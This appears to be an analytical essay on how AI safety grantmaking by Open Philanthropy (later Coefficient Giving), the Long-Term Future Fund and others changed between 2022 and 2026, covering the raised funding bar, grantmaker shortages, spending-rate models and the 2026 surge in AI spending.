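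Before the recovery, JJ Hepburn decided to close AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. He wrote in reply to Parikh's announcement that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of that decision. He gave no details, so the cause may have been slow replies or something else unrelated to the bar.

### Did AI safety grants fall?

The grants that funders have made public suggest a large drop between 2022 and 2023:

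| Funder | AI safety grants, 2022 | AI safety grants, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | just over $70 million | about $46 million |
| FTX Future Fund | about $32 million | none |
| LTFF | about $5 million | about $4.3 million |

The total fell from about $107 million to $50 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made up for part of the loss by giving about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, compared with roughly $18 million for all its causes the year before. With its grants included, the combined total fell by about a third.

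FTX's disappearance is the most certain part of this. The drop of about $24 million at Open Philanthropy is harder to interpret and seems at first to conflict with what its leaders wrote. In January 2023, Karnofsky predicted that longtermist funding would be "flat or up" in the coming years. Berger later wrote that expansion in 2023 had been "more about staffing than funding" and that grants for catastrophic risks had not increased much yet.

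Both men were writing about the whole portfolio, so AI safety grants could fall while the total stayed level. Karnofsky's forecast also covered several years, so one weak year for one area would not prove him wrong.

#### What the database leaves out

Open Philanthropy's public database lists each grant under the programme that made it. Zabel's team paid for a lot of AI safety training and career support, but those grants usually appear under community growth (later renamed capacity building). A count of only the AI programme's grants therefore misses them, as does a count of research grants that leaves out policy work. If a funder gave $50 million to AI research and $10 million to AI training one year, then $40 million and $20 million the next, its total spending on AI safety would be unchanged, but a count of research alone would show a 20 percent fall.

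Open Philanthropy also often takes months to add a grant to the database, so the total for a year that has just ended will look too low compared with earlier years. It never publishes some grants, and Parikh guessed that these might be 10 to 40 percent of all grants.

Late publication probably does not explain the whole fall, though. By autumn 2023 the database showed about $36 million in AI safety grants for January to July, a pace of about $62 million a year, but a later count for the full year came to only $46 million. Since late additions can only raise a total, either Open Philanthropy made at most about $10 million of AI safety grants in the last five months of the year, or the two counts used different definitions.

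A few large grants can also change a year's total. Three of the AI grants in Belfield's list from 2022 were worth about $38 million together, more than half of that year's total:

- $14.5 million for a group of alignment projects on deep learning;
- $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI;
- $10.7 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

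Large grants often cover several years, but counting them by award date assigns all the money to the first year. A grantee that received three years of funding in 2022 could have had enough money for 2023 without appearing in that year's figures.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants probably fell in 2023, but the true decline may have been much smaller than a third. The totals also don't show how much of the decline the higher bar caused, because a shortage of staff to evaluate proposals would have lowered them in the same way.

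### Was the field short of money or of grantmakers?

By July 2023, grantmakers were telling alignment researchers that, after years of struggling to find enough good projects, they now had more good projects than money. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, but some figures supported this. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund run by Habryka's organisation and backed mainly by Tallinn, had set out to distribute $5 million and received about 600 applications asking for roughly $150 million.

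The grants the LTFF put on hold are better evidence than the number of requests, many of which may have been weak. The fund's managers had judged those projects to be above the bar but could not pay for them. Lawrence Chan, who assessed a batch of AI safety applications for the fund, wanted to support between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford.

There is equally direct evidence that Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers. Its budget allowed spending to double, but Cotra was the only person focused mainly on technical AI safety grants. Favaloro, who later set up a second technical grantmaking team there, agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held the work back too much over the previous year or two. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy advertised jobs in all its catastrophic risk teams because they felt "pinched" (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Berger regretted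 that hiring had lagged so far behind grantmaking, because it left Open Philanthropy unable to take all the opportunities created by public interest in AI.

Bergal warned against concluding that a project was not cost-effective just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it, since in many cases nobody there had looked at it. She estimated that only about 10 percent of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

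#### Why small grants suffered most

A shortage of grantmakers affects small requests more than large ones. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 hours whatever the size of the grant. An evaluator who approves a $1.3 million grant, Open Philanthropy's average for AI safety in 2022, moves $65,000 per hour of work, compared with $1,730 for an average LTFF grant of $34,600. Even if the small project does several times as much good per dollar, a busy evaluator will usually achieve more by working on the large one.

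An independent researcher who needed $40,000 could therefore run into both shortages. Open Philanthropy had the money but almost nobody to read the proposal, while the LTFF might like the proposal but not have the money to fund it.

#### Why not give the LTFF more?

Open Philanthropy capped its match at $3.5 million and made the money depend on other people's donations. A staff shortage alone doesn't explain this, because the LTFF had already evaluated its applications and Open Philanthropy could have covered the whole $4.1 million gap with very little work of its own.

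Open Philanthropy limited its support partly because it wanted the LTFF to become independent, and a larger grant would have made the fund more dependent. But Zabel's remark about conserving support for the best projects suggests that the bar mattered too. Open Philanthropy had other uses for the money and was not convinced that the LTFF's next grants were better. Habryka rated some of those grants very highly and disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, so at least part of the shortage came from disagreement about what was worth funding.

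More money would not have solved all of the LTFF's problems either. Bergal, the fund's departing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that most fund managers worked between three and ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and that EA Funds had one full-time employee. Applications to the fund rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Half of its applicants in the period to April 2023 waited more than 29 days for an answer, and the average wait across the fund's history was 54 days. Bergal thought the fund had become significantly less reliable since FTX collapsed. Habryka was unsure how much good it could do with more than about $2 million of extra money.

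Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, described a less visible problem in reply to Bergal. Managers with little time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions, which favoured applicants they already knew. The fund was also less likely to back ambitious new organisations, which take longer to assess. An unknown applicant could be well above the bar and not get funded because nobody had time to look into the application.

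#### How the higher bar added to the work

The two shortages also made each other worse. While money seemed plentiful, Zabel's small team could approve most reasonable requests quickly. After the bar rose, more requests were close calls that grantmakers had to compare more carefully. Bergal noticed this at the LTFF, where decisions became harder and their stakes higher just as more applications were arriving. Open Philanthropy was reluctant to spend long on tier 5 requests, so funding for a project near the bar could depend on how busy the evaluator was.

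This helps explain why a staff shortage that had been building since 2019 caused so much trouble in 2023. Ample funding had made up for the shortage, and the Future Fund had handled some of the applications, using its own staff and a network of outside people who could recommend or make grants. When it closed, Open Philanthropy and the LTFF took on its applicants without gaining anyone to evaluate them.

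Open Philanthropy responded by hiring. It had added more than 30 people across the organisation by September 2023, and Cotra wrote in October that it was recruiting for over 20 more roles in its catastrophic risk teams. This hiring suggests that it expected to have money for them to grant. But that recruitment round was still finishing in March 2024, too late to help people who had applied for grants in 2023.

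## Was the new spending plan too cautious, and was the bar kept?

The higher bar came from a plan to spread longtermist money over 20 to 50 years. Bogdan, a commenter on Karnofsky's January 2023 announcement, thought this was very conservative for work on AI. Many people had come to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, sooner than that. Cotra had publicly moved her forecast earlier, yet Bogdan knew of no matching change in Open Philanthropy's spending plans. He suggested considering scenarios in which it would spend at least the AI money within five to ten years.

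Another commenter argued that anyone who believed in short timelines should spend all the money for AI safety immediately, or invest it in something that would still be useful after transformative AI arrived. The commenter saw no sense in setting up 50 years of slow funding for alignment research if AI would match human abilities within 20.

### How slow was the plan?

Open Philanthropy seems to have started by spending about 4 percent of its longtermist capital a year, half of the 8 percent that would use it up in about 20 years. Karnofsky did not publish the starting rate, so the 4 percent is inferred from his remark that spending could roughly double.

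With a 5 percent return, a fund that spent 4 percent of its initial capital each year would grow by a third over 20 years. If it spent 8 percent instead, it would still have 62 percent of its initial capital after ten years, and if transformative AI arrived then, that money would not have funded anything.

Karnofsky replied that aiming to spend everything in less than 20 years would not obviously be right even for someone who expected transformative AI much sooner. A funder might want extra capital for a "crunch time", when AI is close enough to make it much clearer what needs doing. The forecast might also be wrong, and even a 10 to 25 percent chance that transformative AI would take longer was some reason to hold money back. He agreed that faster spending could make sense if existing projects were strong enough even with a lower bar. But staff had taken a rough look at how the projects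 ranked and did not think they were.

An invented example shows how much money these reasons might justify keeping. Suppose a funder expects transformative AI in ten years but sees a 25 percent chance that it will take 20. Work in the first decade is useful either way, but work in the second is useful only if AI is late. If both decades offer similar projects and returns are logarithmic, the funder should use 80 percent of its capital for the first decade and save the rest for the second. It could then spend about 10 percent of its initial capital a year in the first decade. The chance of a late arrival therefore isn't enough to justify spending only 4 percent a year, and the case for that rate also depends on the need for money in crunch time.

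The table shows how important crunch-time work would have to be for each rate to be right.

| Yearly spending in the first decade, as a share of initial capital | Share of today's capital this uses | Importance of crunch-time work, compared with all the decade's ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4% throughout | 80% | None |
| 4%, then 6%, then 8% from the third year | 56% | About half |
| 4% throughout | 31% | About twice |

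Karnofsky expected good projects to multiply and had left room for spending to grow with them, so his plan was closest to the one that rises from 4 to 8 percent, which is fairly easy to defend. Staying at 4 percent is much harder to defend, because it makes sense only if crunch time matters more than everything before it.

These figures are based on the assumption that projects get worse only gradually as spending rises. If the projects just below the bar were as weak as staff thought, saving the money could be right even with short timelines. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could check how weak those projects were, because the ranking was private.

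### What the spending models found

Tristan Cook, who had worked on models of this problem, agreed with Karnofsky in the same discussion and said the models allowed for a crunch time. But three months earlier, Cook and Corlouer had concluded in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) that funders should be spending faster.

In their model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year it spends some on safety research and some on gaining influence over how AI is developed, and it invests the rest. Both kinds of spending raise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, turns out well. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. They use the model to find the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success.

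The table gives the approximate best spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the improvement over spending 4 percent a year indefinitely, which is also the rate Open Philanthropy seems to have started from.

| Median forecast for AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38% better) | 30% (39% better) | 35% (12% better) |
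| 2040 | 18% (18% better) | 12% (15% better) | 8% (6% better) |
| 2050 | 15% (12% better) | 10% (12% better) | 5% (2% better) |

In this model, spending a constant 4 percent is a serious mistake if AGI is near, but does almost no harm if AGI is distant and hard to make safe.

Those results leave out crunch time. Cook later ran a simulation that allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs and included a period of warning before AGI, when funders could spend part of their remaining money. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. The best two-stage plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and about 6 percent afterwards, close to what Karnofsky had in mind. Cook thought the rates would probably have been higher without the warning period. In the original model, however, adding a warning period raised the best rate, so it is unclear whether crunch time is a reason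 to save.

The model's inputs, about 40 in all, were also rough. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". He started from $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, more than half of it Bankman-Fried's, and assumed it was growing by 20 percent a year. FTX collapsed a few weeks later. In the model, a funder should spend more slowly if it has less money or expects slower growth, so the collapse weakened the case for the highest spending rates.

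Another forum model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave a best spending rate of no more than 5 percent a year, even with an aggressive forecast for AGI. The models' results range from 4 to 35 percent, so they can't show that Open Philanthropy's starting rate was wrong, though it was at the bottom of that range. Cook later guessed that money would probably not be useful after superintelligence arrives, and that more aggressive giving therefore made sense.

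### The review kept the bar

After reviewing how to divide money between the two portfolios, Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher bar for catastrophic risks. Berger reported in March 2024 that it also aimed to roughly double its spending in those areas over the next few years, if it could find enough projects above the bar. It did not want to spend more by accepting less cost-effective grants, "at least right now".

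If the rate had started at about 4 percent, doubling it would have brought spending to roughly the 20-year pace, assuming the capital stayed the same. Staff thought this might be possible because the number of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50 percent a year. If that growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would eventually have to lower the bar or move the money to other work, and it had not decided which. It had already freed up money in the budget by cutting its funding for GiveWell's charities to $100 million a year.

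Spending on catastrophic risks hardly rose in 2023, and in 2024 Open Philanthropy committed only about $50 million to technical AI safety research. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that this was too slow and that Open Philanthropy was "now playing catchup". He blamed the delay on difficulty hiring senior staff, including a failed search for someone to lead the technical work, and on disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Staff had also been slow to see that AI progress was making safety research more productive.

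These reasons did not include saving money for crunch time. Berger still considered it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster because of AI.

### From $168 million to over $1 billion

By September 2026 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was spending far more than the review had planned. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures:

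| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

The AI figure for 2024 is not comparable with the $46 million counted for 2023, which left out much of the fieldbuilding.

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, was almost as large as the 2024 total. Some grants cover several years, so yearly spending is growing more slowly than commitments. For example, Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three.

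### Why did spending rise so fast?

Part of the increase came from a recovery in the funders' wealth. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put Good Ventures' available assets about 50 percent above their level at the end of 2023. If the AI budget had grown in proportion, it would have risen from $168 million in 2024 to about $252 million in 2025. That rise of about $84 million is less than half of the actual increase.

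New staff and better projects probably account for much of the rest. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), grants for technical AI safety, the area Berger thought hiring problems had held back, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That rise was about 60 percent of the increase across the AI work. Favaloro's new team published a detailed request for proposals, shortened the approval process for it, and made more than 200 grants during the year. But Berger also thought that more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier. Because more staff and better projects arrived together, the totals don't show how much each contributed.

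Other donors also gave more through Coefficient Giving, supplying over $200 million across all causes in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Good Ventures still provided most of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed that year.

In 2026, donors who had not yet given anything seem to have mattered more. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time starting organisations that could use large sums later. Within six months, AI giving was on track to almost triple. Staff sped up the grantmaking process that spring, but their financial expectations had also changed. In July, Coefficient Giving wrote in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that its forecasts of future giving by Good Ventures and others, which depended on the value of some very volatile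 assets, had "shifted a lot in just a few months".

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes the likely source of much of this money. Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list their shares, and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean giving about $37 billion, several times what the Gates Foundation spends.

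Coefficient Giving also attributed the faster AI spending to shorter timelines. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner, citing rapid progress in AI capabilities and the leading companies' revenue growth. But the budget for GiveWell's charities grew even faster over the same months, from $175 million to $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving described AI progress as only a secondary reason for that increase. This suggests that the expected money drove much of the growth in both areas, and that shorter timelines added to it in AI.

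According to the July announcement, Good Ventures had "long preferred to spend faster", and the forecast made its advisers more willing to agree. So at least in global health, some of the earlier caution came from the advisers rather than the couple whose money it was.

### Was the bar lowered?

Coefficient Giving raised its bar for global health to about 2,100x in 2023. It lowered the bar to about 2,000x in December 2025 and then halved it to about 1,000x in July 2026, which returned it to its level in 2022 and 2023.

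Coefficient Giving has announced no such change for catastrophic risks. Berger made the last clear public statement in March 2024, when the higher bar was still in force. Because that bar never had a number, Coefficient Giving could lower it without anyone outside noticing.

Both financial reasons for raising the bar in 2022 have since weakened or disappeared. The available assets were still about 25 percent below their end-of-2021 level in March 2024, but they have since roughly recovered if the later figure for Good Ventures measures the same thing. Staff also expect large new donors again, as they did before FTX failed. By the reasoning used to raise the bar, it should now come down, unless the number of good projects has grown fast enough to use the extra money.

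As a rough estimate, if projects above the bar increased by 50 percent a year, the rate Berger reported, AI spending could have grown from $168 million in 2024 to about $378 million in 2026 without lowering the bar. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than two and a half times that. If returns are logarithmic, a bar about 60 percent lower would explain the difference.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. A staff shortage had kept the 2024 total down, which probably left many projects above the bar unfunded. Multi-year grants inflate the 2026 total. Faster AI progress may also have made the same research more valuable, which would allow weaker projects to meet an unchanged bar.

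Coefficient Giving's current grantmaking offers mixed evidence on whether it has kept its bar. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", and considers staff time the main limit on its impact, so it could spend much more by evaluating more strong projects, without accepting weaker ones. But it is also urging its best grantees to plan for larger budgets, including more computing power and higher salaries. Extra money for the same project usually achieves less, so these larger grants would normally mean accepting a lower return, unless the grantee's opportunities have improved.

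Coefficient Giving may have kept the bar, but the public evidence can't confirm it. Berger had expected to revisit the division of money between the portfolios before the end of 2026, and that review might have settled the question. The $1 billion for GiveWell already replaced part of the earlier decision, but none of the blog posts Coefficient Giving listed between September and mid-November 2026 presented a new review.

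The new spending also depends on a forecast of other people's wealth, as the lower bar did before November 2022, but this time Coefficient Giving has stated the risk openly. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the increase in that portfolio as a one-off surge, and treats future funding as equally likely to be much larger than expected or to be low or zero. If the money doesn't arrive, organisations that have expanded could face another sudden rise in the bar.

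### Did waiting pay off?

The faster spending in 2026 doesn't by itself show who was right. Karnofsky's plan called for it if crunch time was approaching, and his critics had wanted it three years earlier.

Waiting did have a financial benefit. Open Philanthropy's assets were near their low when it set the new bar, and money it kept invested could grow a great deal in the recovery. But nobody could have counted on that in January 2023, so the benefit is weak evidence about whether the plan was wise. A better argument for waiting is that safety research became more productive as AI models improved. Some experiments that funders can pay for in 2026 were impossible in 2023 because the models they study did not exist.

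Coefficient Giving's own reasons for hurrying support the critics' case. It argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. That was just as true in 2023. A funder that waits until crunch time to build up the field may find too few organisations able to use its money.

The training programme MATS shows how much the timing of a grant can matter. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and it reported that over 80 percent of its alumni were working full-time on AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose MATS as an example of success, so most early grants probably did less well. But a larger grant in 2026 could not have produced researchers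 who already had several years of experience in the field.

Training researchers and hiring grantmakers cost little compared with Open Philanthropy's capital, so it could have done much more of both in 2023 and still kept most of its money for crunch time. Saving the capital was easier to justify than being slow to build the staff and organisations needed to spend it.
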